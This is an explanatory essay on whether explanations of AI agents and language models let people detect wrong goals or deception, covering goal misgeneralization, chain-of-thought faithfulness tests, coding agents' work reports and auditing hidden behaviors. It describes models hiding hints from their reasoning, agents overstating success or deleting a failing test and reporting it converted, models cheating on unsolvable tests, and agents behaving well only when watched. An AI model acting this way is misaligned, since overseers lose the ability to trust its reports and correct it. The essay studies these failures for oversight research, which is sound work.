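The full explanations did not improve people's performance. Those who saw them identified the right action in 42.59 percent of cases and found a correction that worked in 17.03 percent, compared with 42.22 and 18.5 percent for the other group. They still reported significantly more confidence in their understanding and rated the explanations as more useful. Because both groups saw some explanation, the study shows only that the extra detail did not help with this task, not that explanations in general are unhelpful.

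*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) reports a large benefit. The researchers trained agents to make coffee from odd ingredients, such as lava, in a modified version of the game Crafter. Each agent trained in a kitchen that never changed, then went wrong when the researchers removed, moved or blocked an object.

Each explanation is a drawing of the scene in which the agent would have taken the correct action, made using a network that learns to predict what the world looked like one step earlier. All 70 participants watched a video of each failure and saw four snapshots from it, and 37 of them also saw the drawn scene beside each snapshot. To describe the cause, all participants picked one of four objects and one of four phrases, such as one meaning that someone had moved the object, so a random guess would be right 1 time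 in 16.

| Change to the kitchen | Correct without drawn scenes | Correct with drawn scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Inessential object removed | 3.0% | 27.0% |
| Essential object moved | 33.3% | 86.5% |
| Essential object blocked | 27.3% | 62.2% |
| Essential object removed | 42.4% | 83.8% |
| All four | 26.5% | 64.9% |

This is the clearest benefit in any of these studies, and the people who saw the drawn scenes took no longer to answer. But the task suited the explanation unusually well. The cause was always a difference between the kitchen the agent had learned and the kitchen it was in, and the explanation showed pictures of the two side by side. The researchers also chose a snapshot from the moment the agent first went wrong, and someone investigating a real failure would have to find that moment themselves. The agents' goals were correct, so the study didn't test whether people would recognize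 a wrong one.

### CoinRun: a coin detector in an agent that ignores the coin

In both Ms. Pac-Man studies, the researchers based the answer key on the training reward. That key is wrong for an agent with a misgeneralized goal.

The standard example is the CoinRun agent of Langosco and colleagues, which runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to the end of the level even when the coin is somewhere else. In a goal identification test, a participant who answered "run to the right" for this agent would lose a point, because "collect the coin" would count as the correct answer.

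No study has tested members of the public on this agent's goal, but two groups of researchers examined agents of this kind with interpretability tools. These agents have an actor output, which chooses the action, and a critic output, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimate helps train the actor but doesn't directly affect the agent's actions.

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced the critic's estimate of the chance of success to groups of neurons, including ones that respond to coins, enemies, buzzsaws and the edges of platforms. The estimate once jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single step when a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall, evidently because the network mistook the shape for a coin.

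They also used these groups to work out why the agent failed about 1 level in 200. In one case, an enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw from view, and the agent, which has no memory, jumped into the buzzsaw.

To check their account, Hilton and colleagues edited the network by hand to make it blind to buzzsaws and tested it on 10,000 levels. Buzzsaws ended 12.76 percent of the levels, up from 0.37 percent before the edit, while failures from other causes hardly changed. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited network, buzzsaws ended 32.20 percent of the levels, so the edited network must still have had other ways of detecting them. Still, this is better evidence of faithfulness than most explanations of agents have.

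When other researchers later tried the same network on levels with the coin somewhere else, it ran past the coin too, although a reader of this analysis would naturally conclude that the agent is after the coin. The analysis wasn't wrong about the network, but it covered only levels with the coin at the end. Like the corridor's training states, those levels can't distinguish the two goals.

Langosco and colleagues made attribution maps for their agent's critic. The maps highlighted the wall at the end of the level at least as strongly as the coin, which was a useful hint. They then compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The coin made no discernible difference, but the estimates were much higher at the end of the level. This suggests the agent's goal is to reach the wall.

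That is also wrong, at least for the part of the agent that acts. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept running to the right in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. An explanation can therefore be accurate about the critic and still give the wrong goal for the agent's behavior. Changing the level and observing the agent settled the question, much as hiding the opponent did in the Pong case.

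Hilton and colleagues suspect that readable groups of neurons form only where training is varied. Two researchers judged an average of 20 percent of the groups interpretable after training on 100 levels, compared with 84 percent after training on 100,000. These judgments were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues call the idea highly unproven. If it is right, training on more levels of the same kind would make the game's objects easier to identify inside the network. It would not help show whether the agent is pursuing the coin or the coin's location, because the coin is always at the end of the level.

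### Color, shape or a color channel

People can misdescribe an agent's goal even after seeing what it does in a changed situation. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. The obvious description is that the agent prioritizes color over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler version of this maze. When they gave the original choice to 100 agents that differed only in their random training seed, most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred the line. Someone who saw only the second test might conclude that these agents choose by shape.

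This seems to happen because of how the agents receive images. They receive each screen as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in both red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either grid. An agent that relies on the green grid can hardly detect a red line, so it goes for the yellow gem. Which grid an agent relies on depends on chance.

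To test this, the researchers removed the background patterns and gave 100 new agents a choice between a red line and a green line. Overall, the agents split about evenly. Their choices accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. This supports the explanation well, but some agents didn't fit it. One preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem.

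This is a problem for identifying goals, because neither "yellow things" nor "lines" describes well what these agents look for, and few people would think to list "anything bright in the green channel" as a candidate goal. An explanation that fits one trained agent may also be false of another from the same training procedure. In a further set of 512 agents that again differed only in their seeds, exactly one capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

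### Why some explanations helped

Accuracy doesn't separate the explanations that helped from those that didn't, as the Space Invaders screens show. Even an exact explanation can be of little use. In *STL* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann tested the common belief that people can check an autonomous system by reading formal rules for its behavior, written here in signal temporal logic, a mathematical language for specifying what must happen and when. Sixty-two people, some already familiar with such methods, judged whether a set of rules would keep an agent safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag. They were right 45 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The rules left nothing vague or hidden, so people must have made mistakes in working out what they implied.

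The explanations that worked required much less of this reasoning. Someone who sees a ship that never moves, or two pictures of a kitchen with an object missing from one, can see the answer directly. To infer a goal from a saliency map, a person has to guess why the highlighted objects mattered and then imagine what kind of agent would care about them. In the driving study, people had to generalize from ten explained crashes to new ones. Huber and colleagues found both outcomes in a single experiment. Their screens helped people identify which object mattered, but didn't help them work out what that meant for the score.

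The questions in the successful studies were also narrower. Participants knew that something was wrong and chose the defect or cause from a short list that contained it. But this can't fully explain the difference in results, because the participants who saw real Space Invaders screens had the same list and did badly. The studies also differ in their games, participants and scoring, so any account of why their results differ is tentative. A better test would give the same explanations to people with and without a list, and include some agents with nothing wrong.

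Even the best of these explanations might not have revealed the CoinRun agent's wrong goal. The redrawn Space Invaders screens worked because the ship moves around in ordinary play, so it stood out when it alone stayed still. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin and the end of the level always appear together. A generative network trained on those levels would probably change both or neither, so a person looking at its pictures couldn't tell which one the agent was running toward.

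## When the agent explains itself

The explanations in those experiments all came from outside the agent. A language-model agent can explain its own behavior in words, which adds new ways for an explanation to be wrong. Suppose the soldier could talk, and someone asked why it left the bridge. Whatever produces its sentences may have no access to whatever produced the move. Its answer may instead repeat a common pattern in its training text, where soldiers often leave their posts to save somebody. Or training may have taught it to avoid the true answer because that answer leads people to retrain it. Its answers may also change when it recognizes a test, unlike a decision tree, which can be wrong about an agent but stays the same when a researcher examines it.

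### The hint test

Researchers have mostly tested self-explanations on the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The usual test plants a cause and checks whether the reasoning mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors option A.
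3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint as a reason.

If the hint changes 200 of 1,000 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 50 of those, the score is 25 percent. The researchers know one cause of the answer because they put it there, which is the strength of the design. But models also change their answers by chance. If 40 of the 200 would have switched to that option anyway, the reasoning correctly omitted the hint in those cases, and the fairer score is 50 out of 160, or 31 percent.

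In 2025, Anthropic ran this test on its Claude 3.7 Sonnet and on DeepSeek's R1. Across several kinds of hint, Claude mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time on average, and R1 39 percent. For hints that involved wrongdoing, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the figures were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

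Anthropic then trained a model in settings that rewarded it for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to follow the hint more than 99 percent of the time, but in most of the settings it mentioned the hint less than 2 percent of the time. It often argued for the wrong answer instead. This is more worrying than the first result, because the model had learned a strategy its designers didn't want and its reasoning gave almost no sign of it. But the questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning. On a task that requires long written work, the real reason for a model's answer may be harder to leave out of the text.

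*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran the test on 12 open-weight models, including R1. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of cases. The rate also depended on the type of hint. Models acknowledged only 35.5 percent of hints that appeared to be their own earlier answers, and 53.9 percent of those that appealed to someone's opinion.

The judges differ too, so these figures don't show that models have improved since 2025. Young scored R1 at 74.8 percent with one judge and 94.8 percent with another, while Anthropic scored it at 39 percent. A keyword search found an acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, but a final answer usually omits most of the reasoning, and a keyword count can't distinguish suppression from brevity.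 Either way, a user who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests lose their value as models improve, because better models no longer follow the hints. They quote Anthropic's statement, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no workable test of reasoning faithfulness at the time. But recent Claude models still follow some hints, though wrong ones less often than right ones. Other current models readily follow hints about what a user wants to hear.

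### Hints that arrive through tools

An agent gets much of its information from emails, files and search results rather than from the user's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the source of information affects what a model's reasoning mentions. In one scenario, a model must give its view on a county board's vote about resettling Afghan refugees, and a cue reveals the user's politics. The cue appears, with identical wording, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It is either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as a browser history, from which the model has to infer the preference.

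They tested 15 models from eight families and counted how often the answer followed the preference. Among those answers, they counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user. This is stricter than counting mentions, because reasoning can mention a preference and then adopt it without ever stating that it will. If C is the share of answers that follow the cue and V is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision, the share of hidden cases is

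U = C(1 − V).

If a model follows 50 percent of cues and acknowledges doing so in 60 percent of those cases, its hidden share, meaning the percentage of all cues it follows without acknowledgment, is 20 percent. A model that follows 10 percent of cues and never acknowledges it has a hidden share of 10 percent, although its reasoning looks far worse by the usual score, which counts only how often the model acknowledges the cues it follows.

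Answers followed the preference in 43 to 58 percent of cases, depending on the kind of cue. In all 15 models, the reasoning stated the decision less often when the model had to infer the preference, and less often when the cue came from a tool result than from a user message. The gap between tool results and user messages was 3 to 21 percentage points. Most hint tests put the hint in the user's message, so they probably make agents look more open than they are.

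Gema and colleagues also searched the reasoning texts for signs that models recognized the test. In 11 of the 15 models, fewer than 5 percent of the texts showed such signs in any condition, but the share reached 14.1 percent for Kimi K2.6 when the user's message stated the preference outright. Removing these cases hardly changed the results. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning changed the difference between tool results and user messages by at most 7 points, in either direction. These checks can't rule out awareness that a model doesn't write down.

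Seeing the models' reasoning helped an overseer only a little in detecting tailored answers. GPT-5.6-Luna, a language model serving as the monitor, judged answers from eight of the models and had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.73 with the reasoning. Without the reasoning, its AUROC was 0.01 to 0.02 lower for cues in user messages and not detectably lower for cues in tool results. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker monitor, gained slightly from the reasoning in every condition.

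### Incomplete, inconsistent or unfaithful?

Hint tests count every omission as a fault. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a verbal explanation has to leave out most of what a network computes, so an omission may make it incomplete rather than false. For some models, more than half of the reasoning texts that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. When models were allowed to reason at greater length, they mentioned the hint up to 90 percent of the time in some settings.

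A larger budget is less reassuring if it allows more attempts rather than longer ones. A model that mentions the hint in a quarter of its attempts has a 90 percent chance of mentioning it at least once in eight attempts (1 − 0.75⁸), but an overseer usually reads only one. An omission makes an explanation misleading as well as incomplete when the omitted factor decided the answer. For example, if the model chose option A because of the professor's remark but its explanation argues for A without mentioning the remark, a reader will wrongly expect the model to choose A without the remark too.

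Parcalabescu and Frank argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that such tests measure only self-consistency. An unfaithful explanation can pass them, because the parts of the network that produce it may not overlap with those that produce the answer. A model that behaves harmfully only when a trigger appears may also be perfectly consistent until then. Parcalabescu and Frank add that a model shouldn't be expected to mention a cue it didn't recognize. Gema and colleagues checked whether 11 of their models recognized the cue, and each identified the preference correctly in more than 80 percent of cases.

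Parcalabescu and Frank also propose their own measure, CC-SHAP, which relies less on the wording of the outputs. It estimates how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. If the professor's remark contributes heavily to the answer but hardly at all to the explanation, the score is low. Across 11 models and five tasks, CC-SHAP and the earlier tests gave differing results for the same models and data. Parcalabescu and Frank still describe CC-SHAP as a measure of self-consistency, which is fair because two quite different computations can depend on the same words.

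Mayne and colleagues take a more practical view, in which an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. An overseer who can make such predictions may not need to know which parameters produced the text. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, similarly argues that most safety analyses don't need faithfulness in every situation. It suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks too long to do without writing out steps, rather than as a story about its reasoning.

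This answers the objection for most everyday purposes. An engineer who wants to know whether an agent will mishandle next week's invoices can check the agent's explanations against how it handles this week's invoices. The answer is weakest for an agent that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, because every prediction anyone can check will then come true. Predictive scores from harmless settings give little information about that case, and even in those settings 5 to 15 percent of self-explanations misled every observer.

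### Agents' reports of their own work

When a coding agent finishes a task, it usually gives the developer a report of what it did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) checked 435 such reports against the records of the work. The reports came from SWE-chat, a public collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. Of these reports, 162 (37 percent) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported, and 57 contained three or more.

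To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, the researchers studied a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They sorted these into eleven subtypes, and a few claims belong to more than one.

| Category | Subtype | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | Wrong quantity | 11 |
| | Wrong account of which actions occurred | 13 |
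| | Wrong result of a check | 21 |
| Misattributed evidence | Wrong source | 3 |
| | Wrong feature or component | 13 |
| | Wrong version of the software | 12 |
| Overstated success | Work not complete | 110 |
| | Fails under a condition it should handle | 71 |
| | Intermediate step taken as proof of the result | 56 |
| Faulty technical explanations | Unsupported cause | 25 |
| | Incorrect technical rule | 17 |

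Most of the false claims accompanied real work. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository. In another, an agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the next attempt.

About 69 percent of the challenged claims overstated success, but users have more reason to challenge overstated success than understated success. This sample therefore can't show whether agents' errors tend to make them look good, or how many of the claims were deceptive rather than careless.

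Severe cases are much rarer. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used a language model to judge about 8,600 sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from the research organization Transluce, where she works. She counted a case of misrepresented success as severe if it was blatant and persistent or had significant consequences. The model found such cases in 1.8 percent of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1 percent of 3,627 Transluce sessions. Zhang summarizes the rate as around 2 percent, but that fits only the public SWE-chat data, and the rate for both sets together is about 1 percent.

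Both studies used SWE-chat. Their figures of 37 and 1.8 percent are compatible because Yang and colleagues counted any false or unsupported claim in a report, including a wrong number of items on a to-do list, while Zhang counted only severe cases. A developer deciding how carefully to read reports needs the higher figure. The severe cases are a better starting point for finding agents that deliberately mislead people.

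### False actions and false reasons

All eleven subtypes concern the work or the software. Even the faulty explanations are about why a program failed, not why the agent acted as it did. Anyone with complete records can therefore check most of these claims. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which compares each claim with the record of the session. It caught 87 percent of the false claims, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were false. The same language model caught 60 percent when given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. However, the researchers could not classify 56 of the 395 challenged claims because the records didn't establish the state of the work.

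A log can't settle a claim about reasons in the same way. In one of Zhang's cases, an agent that had to update a set of tests deleted one that kept failing, then reported that it had converted the tests. The log shows that the report was false, and the deletion even appears in the agent's own reasoning. But suppose the agent had reported the deletion and explained that the test was out of date. The log would confirm that the agent deleted the test, but not that it did so for that reason.

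Checking the reason an agent gives requires an experiment. Researchers could restart the agent from the same point many times, changing only whether the test fails, so that it fails in half of the runs and passes in the other half. If the agent deletes the test in 40 of 50 runs when it fails and in 3 of 50 when it passes, the failure was a major cause of the deletion, and an explanation that omits it is misleading. A hint test is the same kind of experiment, but varies the hint instead of the test result. These experiments are practical for a coding task in a sandbox, but not for a decision that can't be replayed.

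### Training for faithful explanations

Training a model to get right answers improves its explanations only up to a point. In Anthropic's study, such training at first made Claude mention hints more often, but the rate leveled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, instead reward the explanation directly. Their method works as follows:

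1. Run the model on a question with a hint and on the same question without it.
2. Give a second language model the hinted question, the reasoning and the answer, and have it predict the answer to the version without the hint.
3. If the prediction is wrong, have the original model rewrite its reasoning to state the hint's influence, and keep a rewrite that leads to a correct prediction.
4. Train the model toward reasoning that led to correct predictions and away from reasoning that didn't.

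The method doesn't penalize a model for following hints. After training, one model concluded that eating a husband's last donut was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its response to match the user's opinion, and then answered that eating the donut was fine. It deferred to the user as much as before training, but a reader could now see that it was doing so.

Hase and Potts report a gain of 35 points on hints. Their abstract calls this accuracy, but the experiments use the geometric mean of two rates:

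G = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared).

Using G instead of accuracy is sensible because, if hints change only 20 percent of answers, a monitor that never raises an alarm is 80 percent accurate but has a G of 0. On a set of logic questions, the share of influenced answers that the monitor detected rose from 12 to 87 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent.

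The method can also be used with general questions, where the second version asks something related instead of removing a hint. The gain on these was only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets it came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict without the reasoning. Training on either hints or general questions didn't carry over to the other. Training on hints did carry over to new kinds of hint, but hardly to hints against an answer, such as a note that marks an option as incorrect. G rose only from 53 to 57 percent for those, compared with 34 to 72 percent for hints in favor of an answer. The model seems to have learned to report one family of influences rather than influences in general.

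In *Directly Optimizing Natural Language Explanations for Behavioral Faithfulness*, Malladi and Srivastava train a separate model, OPeX, to explain another model's predictions. The training rewards explanations that let a reader recover that model's predictions on examples OPeX has seen and predict its outputs on new ones. OPeX's explanations score about 0.99 on the first task and 0.85 on the second, higher than explanations written by people or by much larger language models. Because OPeX explains a different model, it has no self-knowledge to draw on and no behavior of its own to hide. Its explanations describe the other model's behavior but may not match the process that produces it.

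### When the score becomes the target

A score is less informative once developers have trained a model to raise it. Suppose an agent makes 100 false claims and a detector catches 87 of them. The developers then train the agent until the detector flags nothing and gives it a perfect score. If the agent has stopped making the kinds of false claims the detector catches, 13 remain. If it has instead learned to reword them to avoid detection, all 100 remain.

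Yang and colleagues warn of this outcome and cite Qwen-AgentWorld as a precedent. This model, which simulates the environments agents work in, learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. The assurances raised its scores from a language model judge without making the predictions more accurate.

Training against false claims can also reward silence, because an agent that reports nothing makes no false claims. To guard against this, Yang and colleagues suggest comparing three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that hedges everything. A good measure should give the accurate report the highest score.

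A score can still be informative after training if it comes from a test that the training didn't reward. For OPeX, the most useful evidence is a user study, because the training didn't reward people's accuracy. People in the study predicted the model's classifications 15 percent better with OPeX's explanations than with competing ones. For Hase and Potts, the equivalent test is the new kinds of hint, on which their full method reached a G of 81 percent, while a version that used the same reward without rewriting leveled off at around 67 percent.

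Such checks often produce worse results than the training score. For instance, the explanations that Karvonen and colleagues obtained by training helped weak observers but misled strong ones. In the study by Hase and Potts, a model reached 72 percent on hints for an answer but only 57 percent on hints against one, which nobody could have inferred from the first score.

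## From a high score to detection: the argument examined

It is tempting to reason from a high faithfulness score to safety: the explanation scores high, so people who read it could notice a wrong goal or deception. The score alone doesn't support that conclusion. At least five other things have to be true:

- The test includes states in which the fault shows.
- The fault is common enough to affect an average.
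- A reader can work out what the explanation implies.
- The reader thinks to ask about the fault.
- Nobody shaped the explanation to pass the test.

### States in which the fault shows

Suppose the soldier protects farmers while a supervisor is watching and hunts skeletons otherwise. If researchers record all their test states while the supervisor is watching, the explanation that the soldier protects farmers will match every recorded action and let readers predict each one. Recording more states in the same way won't reveal the hunting, just as more training runs in the corridor couldn't distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that walks right.

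Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *AuditBench*, where they planted hidden behaviors in language models. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. An investigating agent that could only chat with the model rarely found this because, as they write in a summary of the work, the agent can't identify something it never observes. They then gave the agent a tool that makes the model write the user's messages instead of its own. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how it treated people from different AI companies. The tool helped by supplying the missing situations, without explaining anything about the model. With it, the agent identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

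Researchers can add such situations to a test only if they suspect what is missing or search widely enough to find it. A faithfulness score does not help with this, since it is calculated from the states they already have.

### Rare faults

If a fault shows in 1 state in 1,000, an explanation that misses it entirely can still agree with the agent 99.9 percent of the time. Inspecting random states is a slow way to find such a fault. If the fault shows in a share p of states, the chance of meeting it at least once in n independent states is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance, n has to be at least

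ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p),

which is roughly 3/p.

| Fault shows in | Best possible agreement for an explanation that misses it | States needed for a 95% chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 state in 100 | 99% | 299 |
| 1 state in 1,000 | 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 1 state in 100,000 | 99.999% | 299,572 |

These figures are optimistic in two ways. An inspector may see the fault without recognizing it, and one who recognizes it half the time needs 5,990 states instead of 2,995. States from the same run also tend to resemble each other. Suppose runs last 1,000 steps, and the soldier misbehaves throughout one run in every 1,000 and behaves perfectly in the rest. The fault appears in 1 state in 1,000, as before, but someone who inspects three full runs, or 3,000 states, has a 0.3 percent chance of seeing it. They would need 2,995 runs, or about 3 million states.

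Comparing the scores of two explanations is no better. If one describes the fault and the other omits it, they have a 37 percent chance of getting the same score on 1,000 random states, because the sample may include no states where the fault occurs.

A fault is much easier to detect when the evaluator knows where to look. Suppose it appears only when there are no farmers on the map, which is true of 1 percent of states. If it shows up in 1 in 10 of those states, sampling 29 of them gives a 95 percent chance of seeing it. An explanation that misses the fault would also score at most 90 percent on those states, which is much harder to overlook than 99.9 percent across all states. This is another reason to report scores separately for different kinds of situation, although someone still has to choose the kinds.

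### Working out what the explanation implies

A reader may miss the fault even when an explanation contains the relevant fact. People who judged an agent's safety from exact formal rules were right less than half the time, and automated investigators have similar trouble.

One of the AuditBench models cheats on programming problems that have no solution. It writes code that returns the answers the tests expect and presents this as a complete solution. A sparse autoencoder found a feature labeled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The label is close to the hidden behavior, but the investigating agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for faked test results. Another model becomes far more excitable as a conversation goes on. Summaries of its conversations described this change, but the agents mistook it for flattery.

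The investigator in these experiments was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a more capable one might have made the connection. Sheshadri and colleagues think the difficulty is partly general, because checking a hypothesis against evidence is much easier than thinking of the right one among a great many.

### Thinking to ask

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much it matters whether the reader already suspects the fault. They used image classifiers rather than agents, and gave some of them a shortcut. For example, they added a hospital's tag to every hand X-ray from one age group, so that a classifier could recognize the group by the tag instead of the bones. The other shortcuts were a striped pattern and a blurred background.

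To check that a classifier had learned the shortcut, they added the cue to images the classifier had placed in other groups. If more than 85 percent of those images moved to the group associated with the cue, they counted the classifier as faulty. If fewer than 10 percent moved, whatever the cue and group, they counted it as sound.

Heat maps for the faulty classifier marked the tag on tagged X-rays. On a scale where 1 means identical, their similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. But maps for a sound classifier, which did not use the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61. Someone who trusted these maps would have wrongly concluded that the sound classifier relied on the tag. The blurred background was hard to detect with any method, even for someone who knew about it.

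In the second part of the study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, judged classifiers of dog breeds. The researchers told only one of two randomly assigned groups about the possible cues. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend using a classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound, not told | Faulty, not told | Sound, told | Faulty, told |
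|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People rejected the faulty classifier only when they knew about the cue and saw how strongly the classifier relied on named concepts, including the cue. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these explanations can confirm a suspicion about a visible cue but can't reveal an unknown one.

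The median ratings are slightly more favorable to the explanations than that. Among people who knew nothing about the cue, heat maps and concept scores lowered the median rating of the faulty classifier from 4 to 3 and left that of the sound one at 4. These people became unsure, which might prompt a closer look but isn't detection. The influential training images lowered both ratings equally, so they only made people more wary.

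Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied directly in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, asking whether the explanations lack the information or people fail to see it. They replaced the human reader with a trained classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on simple images of shapes. They used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train the classifier to tell the two apart, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. It was right 71 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the cue and the type of explanation, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Heat maps often revealed the fault even when the cue was missing from the image. With heat maps of such images, the classifier was right 84 to 90 percent of the time when the images came from the group associated with the cue.

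So the explanations did contain the information, often in a form people can't see. But the classifier was trained on labeled examples of the fault it had to detect, which makes it more like the participants who knew about the cue than like someone facing an unknown fault. The two studies are compatible, because these explanations can contain traces of a fault that a reader needs to know how to recognize.

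The more encouraging results with game-playing agents have the same limitation, because participants chose the agent's defect or goal from a list that included the correct answer.

### Explanations chosen to please

A high score is weaker evidence when someone has picked the explanation from many that score equally well. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) did this deliberately to test whether such an explanation could make people trust a model they would reject if they understood it.

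The researchers first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use when it advises judges on bail. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include prior jail time and prior failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted included. The model was a readable set of rules, so they could also show it to people directly.

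Next they generated three explanations with an algorithm that looks for short sets of rules that match a model's predictions. They controlled which facts the rules could mention. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
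|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these four facts | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only the two wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

Fidelity differed by less than two points between the three explanations, while trust ranged from 10 to 88 percent. Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but a gap in trust this wide is unlikely to be chance. The researchers had even warned participants that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes.

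The trick works because other facts in a defendant's record carry much of the same information as race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a misleading explanation can have perfect fidelity. If two features always have the same value and the model uses one of them, an explanation that names the other will match the model's output every time. The positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong are nearly such a pair.

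This can happen without any intent to deceive. A developer who generates several accurate explanations and keeps the one users like best applies the same selection, and so does a training process that rewards explanations people approve of.

The remaining six students could question the model instead of reading a fixed explanation. They could ask, for instance, how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. This remedy is promising, but six people is a very small sample. The students also knew what to ask because they had recently told the researchers that race and gender were off limits. Someone checking an agent for an unfamiliar goal has no such list to guide their questions.

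### Useful leads from poor explanations

A low score doesn't make an explanation useless, either. The redrawn Space Invaders screens, for example, exposed the flawed agent even though most of them were false predictions.

AuditBench contains a similar case. Sparse autoencoders gave the investigating agent little help overall, but they helped a lot with one model, which was trained to argue against regulation of AI whenever specific laws came up. An agent that could only chat with this model identified the behavior in 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder's feature labels, several of which concerned regulation and AI governance, it succeeded in 8 of 16. The labels gave the agent a reason to ask about AI policy, but the evidence of the behavior came from the model's answers. Three other tools did better on this model, with 14 or 15 successes each.

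A lead only has to be worth the effort of checking it. Suppose an explanation suggests ten places to look for the soldier's fault, nine of them wrong, and each takes 29 states to check. Checking all ten takes 290 states, a tenth of what random inspection requires.

Bad leads do make agents less accurate, though. Agents that received summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tool that probes models for bad behavior, questioned the model themselves about a third as often as agents without the summaries. They were right 30.9 percent of the time overall, compared with 35.5 percent for agents without the summaries. Another tool altered the model's activations to make it more honest, but the model then often confessed to misbehavior it didn't have. Agents with this tool were right 22.3 percent of the time.

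An explanation can also get credit for an idea that anyone would have had. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which an interpretability tool had suggested the cause of a model's odd behavior. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained translated questions with untranslated answers. In all four, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behavior alone. They add that most of the interpretability case studies in system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, don't compare the tool with someone who simply reads the transcript. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much the tool contributed.

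### Planting a fault and looking for it

Inferring detection from a high faithfulness score depends on many premises, so it is better to measure detection directly. In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants a fault in a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams found a hidden objective in an early game run by Marks and colleagues in 2025. Such games take a lot of resources, and a team that has learned the answer can't play the same game again.

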